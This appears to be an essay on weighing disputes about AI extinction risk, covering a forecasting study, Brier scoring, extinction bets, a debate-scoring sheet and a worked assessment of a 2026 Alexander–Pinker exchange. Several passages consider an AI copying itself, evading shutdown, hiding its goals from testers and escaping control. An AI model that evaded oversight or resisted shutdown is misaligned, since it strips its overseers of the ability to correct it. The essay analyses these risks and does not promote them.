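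The institute tested this with a smaller group in April and May 2023, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. They recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and two were experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

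Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than AI catastrophe because it excludes a world where AI permanently rules a large and prosperous population.

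| | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The odds of catastrophe implied by the concerned group's estimate were about 333 times those implied by the sceptics' estimate at the start, and 208 times at the end. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

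Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and each group's list for the other side largely matched the other group's own list. Both groups, for example, listed the difficulty of killing everyone as a sceptical argument. This check is weaker than an ideological Turing test, because Rosenberg and colleagues compared the lists themselves, and some participants still felt misunderstood. But it is good evidence that two people can know each other's main arguments and still disagree widely. If neither side changes its view after a long exchange, a judge therefore can't infer from this that someone wasn't listening.

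### The questions that would move each group

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, which in this study are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. A good crux has to be important and reasonably likely to produce a surprise. The sceptics would raise their median estimate to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But they gave that only a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn little from the question.

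Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much each group could expect to learn. The table lists four of the top questions for each group, with median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Group it matters to | Chance the group gives it | The group's risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) halve their estimates of the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% |
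| Two major powers declare war on each other for a year or more | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% |
| Most people who have studied alignment carefully accept a solution in theory | Concerned | 5% | 2% |
| The median superforecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% |
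| Top superforecasters think it over 90% likely that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% |
| An AI deliberately changes or heavily influences the result of a democratic election | Sceptics | 0.3% | 1% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million because it sought power | Sceptics | 5% | 0.2% |

The question about evaluators was one of the best at narrowing the gap. If evaluators found those abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, and if they didn't, the concerned group would worry less. The concerned group's median hardly depends on the answer because its members disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that AI was dangerous, while others thought it would show that people could detect the danger in time. Even this question would narrow the gap between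 a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Each group's top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the alignment researchers became much less worried, the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change at all. This isn't necessarily closed-minded, since participants probably thought that new evidence would be the reason if people whose reasoning they trusted changed their minds. Still, a famous convert from one camp may have no effect on the other.

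The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that at least one of a wider set of disasters would happen within the next thousand years. These included the loss of half the population and very low well-being. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

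### Where each group put the burden

Each group thought the other was making the extraordinary claim and so needed to provide extraordinary evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have displaced less intelligent ones, as humans did when they wiped out large mammals on most continents.

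This affected the arithmetic too. One concerned participant noticed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose either list has five steps, each with a 60% chance given the steps before it:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 7.8%

On the first approach, 7.8% is the chance of extinction. On the second, it is the chance of survival, so the chance of extinction is about 92%. Each approach treats one outcome as the default and assumes the other happens only if five steps all succeed. A judge can test this assumption by asking what happens if one step fails. If a step towards extinction fails, extinction may only be delayed, and if a step towards survival fails, there may still be time to fix it.

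The study can't show which default is right. It involved only 22 people, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed, so its medians don't represent advocates or critics in general. Its labels can also mislead, since one of the sceptics wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Scoring a forecast

Once a question has an answer, a judge can score the forecasts. The usual method is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

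score = (forecast − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards people for saying what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If they say 0% to sound confident, they can expect 0.30, and if they say 50% to be safe, they will get 0.25.

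In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so their score was (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. The experts gave it 8.6% and scored about 0.84. Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have earned.

One bad score proves little, because a forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports similar surprises on three other tests of AI: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result AI achieved. The Brier scores treat each result as a yes-or-no event.

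| Test | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by a wider margin. The four results aren't independent, since one wrong belief about the pace of AI could explain them all, but they favour people who expected fast progress. So does the scenario Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021 for the next five years of AI, which Williams considers surprisingly accurate so far.

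The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which had answers by the time of the scoring. Across those 38, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts more so. For example, the experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than simply predicting no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

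### From capabilities to catastrophe

Advocates can fairly use the AI results against a critic who says AI progress will be slow. The results support the premise that AI systems will become extremely powerful. The other premise, that such systems would destroy humanity, depends on what goals they have and whether people can control them. Nobody scored forecasts about either question.

The tournament's data support treating the two separately. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between how accurate participants have been so far on the short-term questions and how high they estimated the long-term risks to be.

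The 2023 study gives a further reason for caution. The median concerned participant gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 20%. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20% if this happened and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. By their own account, a mathematical breakthrough like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would barely have changed either group's estimate. But Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people don't always update as they say they will.

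A wrong forecast about the pace of AI matters if a critic relied on it to conclude that catastrophe was unlikely. Suppose a critic gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2050, and catastrophe a 5% chance if it did, for a total risk of 0.5%. If the critic now gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by then and changes nothing else, the total risk rises to 3%. Critics who underestimated the pace of AI should therefore say how much of their confidence came from expecting slow progress.

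### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

A Brier score can be calculated only once the outcome is known, and after extinction nobody would be left to calculate it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022) acknowledge that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback is slow and short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

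In their 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using extinction probabilities in policy, partly because there is no reference class or tested theory to base them on. They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at judging very rare events. Under the Brier score, for example, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 if the event doesn't happen, and a forecast of 0.01% scores 0.00000001. The first forecaster may have overstated the risk a hundredfold, but the difference in scores would be too small to notice among the errors on everyday questions.

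Humanity has only one case, so a judge can't collect more data as they could for a repeatable risk. To favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by 20 to 1, a judge would need over a hundred independent cases without an extinction, all with the same risk of either 0.38% or 3%.

The estimates can also be unstable. Concerned participants in the 2023 study estimated the risk if two deadly AI events happened. Their median was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, and 17%, below their original estimate, when they spent about an hour. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some thought such disasters would make governments act, so the same event could lower an estimate or raise it.

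Defenders of the estimates can reply that a government has to act as if some range of probabilities were true, even if it never writes one down. It can then check whether its decision changes within that range. Suppose a safety measure removes 1% of the risk of extinction, and the government values the loss at $8,000 trillion, as in the earlier example. The measure is worth about $300 billion if the risk is 0.38%, and $2.4 trillion if it is 3%. If it costs $100 billion, the government should take it on either estimate, so the forecasters' dispute doesn't affect the decision. If it costs $1 trillion, the government should take it only on the higher estimate. Similarly, one sceptic in the 2023 study thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that most of humanity dies in the same way as to a 25% chance.

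Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the claim that a measure removes 1% of the risk is as much a guess as the estimate of the risk itself. This is a serious objection, and a more precise estimate of the total risk wouldn't resolve it. They are right that a government shouldn't set policy by treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement. But an unreliable estimate isn't evidence that the risk is small, and we can still use it to learn what a person believes and which of their beliefs to question.

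### Bets on the end of the world

Some people trust bets more than statements because being wrong costs the bettor money. An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work, because an advocate who won couldn't collect and a critic would have nothing to lose by accepting. The critic therefore has to pay first, and the advocate pays back a larger sum if the world survives.

In 2017, Bryan Caplan, who devised the ideological Turing test, bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI wouldn't end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan wins.

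If p is the chance that the world ends in time, Yudkowsky can expect to repay (1 − p) × $200. Ignoring interest, he breaks even when that equals the $100 he received:

100 = (1 − p) × 200, so p = 50%

On these terms, Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance of doom is above 50%, and Caplan gains if it is below. But Yudkowsky got to use the $100 for 13 years. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $129, and the break-even probability would fall to about 35%. At about 5.5% a year, it would grow to $200, and the break-even probability would be zero. Somebody who thought doom impossible could then accept the bet as a loan. So the bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom by 2030 at 50%, and with only $100 at stake, either man might have had other reasons for making it.

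Larger stakes would make the bet more serious but harder to arrange. The critic has to trust the advocate to repay years later, and an advocate who expects the world to end has little reason to save. The result also won't settle much. If the world is still here in 2030, that will cut by about half the odds that an advocate who gave doom a 50% chance by then was right, rather than a critic who gave it almost none. It will barely change the odds for an advocate who gave it 3%.

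Bets on events that would come before a catastrophe avoid the problem of collecting winnings after one. In the 2023 study, the concerned group gave a 25% chance that, by 2030, evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, while the sceptics gave it 1%. Suppose a sceptic agrees to pay $90 if this happens, and a concerned participant agrees to pay $10 if it doesn't. Both should be happy to bet, because the concerned participant expects to gain 0.25 × $90 − 0.75 × $10, or $15, and the sceptic expects to gain 0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $90, or $9. The winner will have been right only about that ability, which is one step in the argument for catastrophe.

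### A scoring sheet for written exchanges

Much of the dispute takes place in essays and replies, with no audience vote and no forecast to score. Steven Pinker has refused a staged debate. A judge can score these written exchanges on how each side argued. The sheet below has one line for each of the earlier steps, and each side gets 0, 1 or 2 on every line, for a maximum of 14.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
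|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Readers can't tell what the claim is, or it keeps changing | The claim is mostly clear, but a gap affects how to answer it | The outcome, date, conditions and probability are as clear as the dispute needs, and stay fixed |
| Starting burden | Assumes that the other side must prove its case | Gives a reason that fits only part of the dispute | Says who must prove what, and gives a reason that fits the purpose of the discussion |
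| Shifts in the burden | Demands proof instead of supporting its own claims | Supports most claims, but raises a demand without explaining why | Supports its claims when challenged, and admits when the other side has met a demand |
| The opposing case | Answers a view that the other side doesn't hold | Gets the conclusion right but leaves out or weakens a premise | States the argument in a form its holder would accept |
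| Objections | Ignores one that would change the conclusion | Replies to it, but misses part of it | Answers or concedes every such objection |
| Testability | Treats every possible result as support | Names a test, but a vague one or one that comes too late | Says which earlier observations would lower its confidence |
| Same standard | Relies on a rule that it breaks itself | Makes an exception for itself with a weak reason | Follows its own rules, or justifies the difference |

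Two judges should score the exchange independently, ideally one who leans towards the advocates and one who leans towards the critics. They should cite the passage behind each score. If their scores on a line differ by one point, they can publish both. If the scores differ by two, one judge has probably missed something, so each should read the passage the other cited and score the line again.

Counting how often the judges agree can show whether they are reading the score sheet in the same way. Two judges scoring two sides on seven lines produce 14 pairs of scores. If they picked numbers at random, about five pairs would match, so six matches are almost no evidence of a shared reading, while 12 suggest one.

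The judges should then score the exchange a second time under the opposite presumption. In the six-move exchange about safety tests, a tie counted against whichever side had the burden of proof, and the burden can also decide the overall result. If, for example, the critic leads by 11 to 9 in the first scoring but trails by 8 to 11 in the second, the verdict should be that the result depends on who had to prove the case. If the same side leads both times, the choice of presumption didn't decide the result.

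### How the sheet can mislead

A high total can hide a fatal fault. A critic who scores 2 on six lines and 0 on the opposing case gets 12 out of 14, but may have spent the whole essay refuting a claim nobody made. Judges should therefore publish the score for each line and highlight any zero. They should also penalize each fault only once. If a distorted summary leads a writer to miss an objection and apply an unfair standard, judges should deduct points only on the line where the fault began.

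The scoring sheet favours writers with more time and space. A 10,000-word essay can define its terms and answer a dozen objections, while a short comment may contain only the one objection that matters. To correct for this, judges can mark a line "not applicable" if a text had no reason to deal with it, and compare averages instead of totals. But a writer could then avoid low marks by saying less, so judges should still give 0 for skipping an objection that would change the conclusion.

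Judges can agree and still be wrong. Two people who read the same blogs may miss the same straw man, which is the reason to choose judges from different camps. Hiding the writers' names would reduce the effect of reputation, but anyone who follows the dispute will recognise Yudkowsky or Pinker after a paragraph. Writers who know the scoring sheet can also raise their scores by conceding a trivial objection or naming a test they are sure to pass.

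A high score doesn't guarantee that a position is true either. In 1983, a doctor could have defended the theory that acid causes ulcers with clear claims, fair summaries and an answer to every known objection. A careless supporter of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who linked ulcers to a bacterium, would have scored much lower despite being right.

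## A worked assessment of the 2026 exchange between Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker argued in public about whether AI is likely to kill everyone. Their exchange is a good test case for the whole procedure because each answered the other at length in writing, and both had publicly stated their views on AI for years.

### How the exchange unfolded

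On 20 September, Alexander posted on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous", and offered to debate him "anywhere, anytime". Pinker declined on 26 September in an open letter. He wrote that debates with an audience vote are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and that they reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who turns up. He had taken part in only one, with Matt Ridley against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton, and didn't think it edifying even though his side won. He then listed four objections to the case for catastrophe.

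Alexander replied on 6 October. He agreed that staged debates are a bad way to find the truth, and joked that he had proposed one only because California law forbids duels. He addressed Pinker's four objections in order, then turned to what he called Pinker's honour. Pinker replied at length on 23 November.

On 27 November, Robbins published her satirical verdict in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. The same day, Pinker was the guest on Shermer's podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), which discussed where "precise-sounding estimates" of extinction come from. On 9 December, 网易 published *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?", 2026), an edited Chinese translation of the November essay.

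### The earlier rounds

The two men had been disagreeing about AI for years. Pinker set out his doubts in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, citing the long record of mistaken predictions and the psychological effects of hearing so many of them. In an early reply, *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018) argued that past mistakes can't justify dismissing every such worry. He also thought Pinker's complaint about wasted resources begged the question, since whether they are wasted depends on whether the risk is serious.

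According to Alexander, Pinker began predicting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI wouldn't get much more intelligent. In 2022, the two took opposite sides in an argument that also involved Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Alexander expected GPT-4 and GPT-5 to avoid the simple mistakes that GPT-3 made, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't.

In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, published a harsher statement of Pinker's view. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that people who worry about AI start from a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Pinker's November 2026 essay centres on a more careful version of this complaint.

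### The two cases in numbered premises

Alexander's case runs as follows:

1. Each generation of GPT models has been more intelligent than the last.
2. Mental abilities tend to rise together, in animals and in AI models.
3. Progress will level off eventually, but nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so below human level.
4. So AI will at some point become more intelligent than people.
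5. Such an AI could have goals that its builders didn't intend.
6. People will hand power over to it.
7. So the chance that AI kills everyone is between one in five and one in three.

Steps 1 to 4 come from Alexander's October letter. Robbins attributes steps 5 and 6 to him. To reach step 7, Alexander also needs the premise that an AI with power and the wrong goals would quite often kill everyone.

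Pinker's case has two parts, one about intelligence and one about the odds:

1. Any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others.
2. It can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.
3. So intelligence isn't a single power that grows until it can do anything.
4. For AI to kill everyone, six events would all have to happen.
5. For the total risk to be 30%, each event would need a chance of about 82%.
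6. The events aren't that likely.
7. So 30% is too high.

Step 6 is an addition, but a safe one, since Pinker offers the calculation to explain why he is so sceptical.

The two men also share some starting points. Pinker has long credited Alan Turing with making it possible to explain thinking without appealing to spirits, so they don't disagree about whether a machine could think. Both accept that AI can do serious harm and support measures to make it safer. Robbins adds that both oppose a ban, but this doesn't fit her own account of Alexander, who finds a future acceptable only if alignment research succeeds or governments permanently ban minds smarter than ours.

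### What each man claims and presumes

Alexander gives a range of odds for extinction but no deadline. A 30% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 3.5% a year, and over a hundred years it is about 0.36%. Someone who thinks 3.5% a year is absurd might accept 0.36%.

Pinker points out that Alexander hasn't given dates, then tries to supply one. He says that 2027, "about six weeks from now", was the most likely year according to the "AI 2027" scenario that Alexander co-wrote. But in the passage Pinker quotes at the start of the same essay, the AI kills everyone in mid-2030, so 2027 must be the year when AI that outperforms people arrives. Pinker adds that the authors' median dates were later. Still, a reader could conclude that Alexander expected everyone to die within about a year.

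In September, Pinker mainly claimed that most doom scenarios are preposterous, which does little to establish the total risk. By November he had a clearer target, Alexander's odds. But "30% is too high" would be true even if the risk were 15%, and most people would consider someone who believed in a 15% risk an advocate. So the claim challenges Alexander's number but doesn't show that the risk is low enough to reassure a government.

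Each man also starts from a default assumption. Alexander presumes that AI will keep improving until someone gives a reason to expect a limit. Pinker presumes that humanity will survive unless a long series of events all favor the AI. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-6 is a good reason for Alexander's default, but it only supports a claim about how capable AI will become. Pinker's default is reasonable for judging whether Alexander has proved his case, but it needs more support if Pinker wants to show that the danger is small.

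### Generations of models and past predictions

Pinker's objection about intelligence has two parts that need different answers. One part is that intelligence isn't a single quantity, and Alexander answers it using views Pinker already holds. Pinker has written about *g*, the statistical pattern in which people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Alexander cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds, and suggests that differences between species may be explained by something as simple as the number of neurons.

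This is a fair way to argue because it starts from something the opponent accepts, but it can mislead. In an earlier email exchange with Pinker, the writer Richard Hanania suggested that arguments over *g* had primed people to imagine a single scale of intelligence for all species and machines. A correlation among rats doesn't show that rats and chatbots belong on the same scale. Alexander has better evidence in AI models, whose abilities have improved together from one generation to the next. That is enough to support his claim about general progress, whatever explains *g*.

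The other half of the objection is that knowledge of the world takes observation and experiment, which would limit an AI's speed and reach. An AI developing a new kind of weapon might have to wait weeks for each laboratory result, however clever it was. Alexander's most impressive example, the solution of Navier–Stokes, can't test this because mathematics doesn't require experiments. A better test would be whether AI greatly reduces the number of experiments that biologists or engineers need.

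Pinker also describes his opponents as expecting "perfect omniscience", but Alexander's argument doesn't require it. A system could be wrong about many things and still outwit people, as people outwit chimpanzees.

Alexander then turns to the record, writing that at each stage Pinker seems to have found it "implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it was already". The 2022 disagreement supports this best, since the two men had committed to different answers and GPT-4 proved Alexander right. The 2023 example is weaker. Pinker noted that models of the time couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, which was an observation, not a forecast. He then said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", but a person can doubt that and still expect AI to improve a great deal.

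Pinker's record is enough to discount his expectations about what the next models will be unable to do, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether those models would kill people. Suppose someone with a good theory of intelligence would get a prediction like the one in 2022 wrong 20% of the time, and someone with a poor theory would get it wrong 60% of the time. One miss would favour the poor theory by 3 to 1, and three independent misses would favour it by 27 to 1. But the same belief lay behind all of Pinker's predictions, and one of the three examples is doubtful, so a judge should use a ratio much closer to 3 to 1 than to 27 to 1.

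### The scenarios and the six steps

Pinker's November essay quotes the ending of "AI 2027" and then goes through similar stories by others. In NetEase's version, these include Nick Bostrom's tiny robots that emerge everywhere at once to hunt people down, Eliezer Yudkowsky's machines that spread on high-altitude winds, and Joshua Clymer's account of an attack that leaves 3% of the population alive. These three stories show what kind of literature Pinker is reacting to, but they aren't Alexander's, and he doesn't have to defend them to defend his odds.

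The six steps are more important because Pinker means them to cover extinction in general. For AI to kill everyone, he argues:

1. Someone must build a truly superhuman AI, able to invent weapons such as airborne microscopic machines.
2. It must adopt the goal, or a subgoal, of killing every human being.
3. It must hide this from the engineers who test and monitor it, and escape their control.
4. It must get the physical means to kill over 8 billion people, including those in remote villages, bunkers and submarines.
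5. It must overcome resistance at every stage from governments, armies, health services, other AI systems and the people themselves.
6. It must carry out the plan perfectly in a world full of surprises.

The arithmetic is right. Six steps with an 82% chance each give:

0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 30%

But 82% is only an average. Each figure is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened, so the figures for later steps may be very high. For example, giving the first step 70%, the second 55% and each of the other four 94% also produces about 30%. Alexander doesn't have to think all six steps are equally likely, but he does need a reason to be so confident about the last four.

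The required average also depends on how finely Pinker divides the story. Steps 4, 5 and 6 overlap a lot, since an AI that has the means to kill people in bunkers and submarines has already overcome much of the resistance. If they count as one step, there are four steps and the average falls to 74%. Splitting each of the six steps in two would raise the average to 90%, though the danger would be the same.

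Other estimates require an average below 82%. The last column shows what Pinker's other five steps would have to average if he accepted that superhuman AI is certain to arrive.

| Total risk | Average for six steps | Average for the other five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 79% |
| 20% | 76% | 72% |
| 5% | 61% | 55% |
| 1% | 46% | 40% |

The top row shows why the argument about GPT models can't settle the argument about odds. Even if Alexander won it completely, Pinker would only have to change "82%" to "79%" and could keep the rest of his argument. The bottom row is a problem for Pinker because, to show that the risk is below 1%, he would have to argue that the steps average less than 46%, which takes much more than showing that 82% is too high.

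Pinker's list also leaves out some routes to extinction. Step 2 requires the AI to want people dead, but just before the list he recounts a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which people die as a side effect of the AI's industry, for instance because its waste heat boils the oceans. Readers of his earlier essays on AI had complained that he kept missing this idea. Step 6 is too strict as well. In the ending of "AI 2027" that he quotes, the biological attack isn't perfect, and drones hunt down the survivors.

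A more careful list would drop the word "perfectly" and let step 2 include an AI that doesn't care whether people live. It would still be a serious challenge to Alexander, who would have to explain how an AI gets from having the wrong goals to controlling enough weapons, factories and power stations that nobody can stop it. Robbins reports part of this argument. Pinker thinks people are protected because the AI needs them to supply chips and electricity, while Alexander thinks people will hand those things over. One test would be whether companies let AI systems run power plants and chip factories with nobody able to overrule them.

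All six steps concern extinction, so even if Pinker is right about every one, people could still permanently lose control of their future.

### Restating, answering and conceding

Alexander quotes Pinker's objection about intelligence in full before answering it, which is the best protection against a straw man. He is less careful with the predictions, where he treats a doubt about exponential growth as a denial of progress. Pinker also quotes well, giving the text of the scenario and linking to where Alexander stated his odds. But he goes wrong in the argument he builds on those quotations, because he treats "perfect omniscience" and a deliberate plan to kill as necessary assumptions, and both are stronger than anything Alexander's case requires.

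Several points did get an answer. Alexander conceded Pinker's objection to staged debates, so Pinker's refusal to take part in one shouldn't count against him. Alexander also answered the objection that intelligence isn't one quantity. Pinker moved from calling most scenarios preposterous to disputing the odds with a general argument, which was an improvement because the new argument addresses the total risk.

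The six steps appeared in November, so it would be unfair to mark down Alexander's October letter for not discussing them. A judge can show that a writer answered an objection by quoting one passage, but to show that he skipped it, the judge has to check the whole text, which here is either a letter of some 10,000 words or an essay that takes 52 minutes to read.

### Changing their minds, and accepting their own rules

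Alexander indicates what would change his mind about intelligence. He says that "we have no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", meaning the level at which progress flattens out, so a good argument for a particular limit should change his view. So should a run of new models no better than GPT-6, although this would count a little less against him because he already accepts that progress will flatten out eventually.

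Pinker's six steps imply some tests of his own view. If AI systems repeatedly hid goals from the people testing them, step 3 would look more likely, and he should raise his estimate. His September letter says bets should be "over verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". That is a sound rule, and the two men could apply it to any step that people can observe before a catastrophe.

The swap test gives mixed results. Alexander judges Pinker on failed predictions, while people who warn of AI catastrophe usually object when critics bring up failed prophecies of doom. The cases differ because Pinker's predictions were about the technology now being debated and came from a theory he still defends. A medieval archbishop's prophecy shares neither a subject nor a theory with Alexander's predictions. But Alexander then has to let critics judge him on "AI 2027" in the same way, which its dates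 make easy.

Pinker's argument is open to the criticism he made of his opponents in 2023, that they relied on long chains of doubtful assumptions. His six-step argument assumes that every step is necessary, but at least two aren't necessary in the form he gives. An advocate could use the same multiplication against him by listing what must go right for people to survive, as the concerned participants in the 2023 forecasting study tended to do.

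Pinker could defend himself by saying that a prediction of extinction is a prediction that many things will happen together. Alexander chose to state a number, so Pinker is entitled to ask what it implies. This argument supports Pinker's method, but not every step on his list.

### The personal remarks

In his October letter, Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said it would be satisfying to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and watch him "squirm". In a post on 20 September, he had accused Pinker of making or helping to spread the claims that people fear AI because they are male and that others can't trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles".

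This is an accusation, so Alexander should support it with evidence. A judge should separate what Pinker wrote in each post from what he only shared, since people share articles without agreeing with every line. Pinker says he has never criticised or publicly disagreed with Alexander, let alone called him names. His denial of any public disagreement is hard to reconcile with their 2022 argument, in which they publicly took opposite sides. He may well never have called Alexander names, but Alexander complained about attacks on "us", not only on himself. In 2023, Pinker wrote that the people discussing existential threats from AI share "a bad epistemic habit" with parts of rationalism and effective altruism, two movements in which Alexander is prominent. That is a rude criticism of how a group reasons, but it is very different from saying that they are afraid because they are men.

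Pinker apologised for "any inadvertent offence" and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity. He also insisted that an attack on an idea isn't an attack on a person. This is correct, though the two are hard to separate in places. According to Robbins, Pinker calls concern for the suffering of AI systems "depraved", and Alexander has that concern.

Stafforini's *Steven Pinker* quotes Alexander telling people who had lost respect for Pinker over AI that respect was the wrong thing to think about, and that they should treat him as a "black box" that produces arguments and evaluate the arguments. This was good advice, but Alexander did not follow it in this exchange. He could reply that he was advising readers, and that his complaint is about the harm Pinker does to public debate. Even so, whether Pinker behaved honourably does not affect whether his six steps are necessary.

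Pinker is more civil than Alexander in September and October. Alexander deserves some credit for announcing which part of his letter would deal with arguments and which with honour, so readers can judge them separately. Robbins says the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man". A judge who rewards the calm one is scoring temperament, so neither point affects the scores below.

### The completed scoring sheet

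The scores cover the arguments about intelligence and about the odds of extinction, but not the rest of the exchange, such as the dispute about whether AI systems can suffer. For the first scoring, Alexander has to prove that the risk is large, and Pinker only has to show that Alexander hasn't proved it.

| Step | Alexander | Pinker |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 1: states the outcome and the odds, but no date | 2: "30% is too high" is all he needs here |
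| Starting burden | 1: the record supports his default for AI progress, but not for extinction | 2: asks the person predicting extinction to show how it would happen |
| Shifts in the burden | 2: supports his claim about intelligence with studies and examples | 2: explains why he won't debate on stage, then makes his case in writing |
| The opposing case | 1: quotes the objection in full, but overstates one prediction | 1: quotes the scenario and the odds, but requires a plan to kill |
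| Objections | 2: answers the point that intelligence isn't one quantity | 2: his six steps still apply if AI passes human level |
| Testability | 1: his 2022 forecast could have failed, but it tested only progress | 1: asks for verifiable predictions, but only in general terms |
| Same standard | 2: judges Pinker by his record, and has published forecasts of his own | 1: relies on the kind of chain that he criticises |
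| Total | 10 | 11 |

In the second scoring, Pinker has to prove that the risk is small, and Alexander only has to show that Pinker hasn't proved it. Two lines change in each man's score.

| Step | Alexander | Pinker |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rises to 2: he needs only a real chance of extinction, so the missing date matters less | Falls to 1: a risk below 30% could still be very large |
| Starting burden | Rises to 2: he can fairly ask why progress would stop | Falls to 1: he can't assume survival, and his reasons cover extinction but not loss of control |
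| New total | 12 | 9 |

The other five lines stay the same because they depend on how well each man argued, not on who had to prove the case. Pinker leads by one point in the first scoring and trails by three in the second, so the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. A reader can reasonably say that Alexander hasn't established a 30% risk and that Pinker hasn't shown the danger is negligible.

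Changing one score could erase Pinker's one-point lead in the first scoring. A judge who leans towards the advocates might give him 0 for the opposing case, on the ground that the AI Alexander fears isn't one set on killing everyone, and the first scoring would then be a tie. A judge who leans towards the critics might give Pinker 2 for applying the same standard, on the ground that the multiplication is a natural use of Alexander's number. Pinker would then lead by 12 to 10 in the first scoring but still trail by 12 to 10 in the second.

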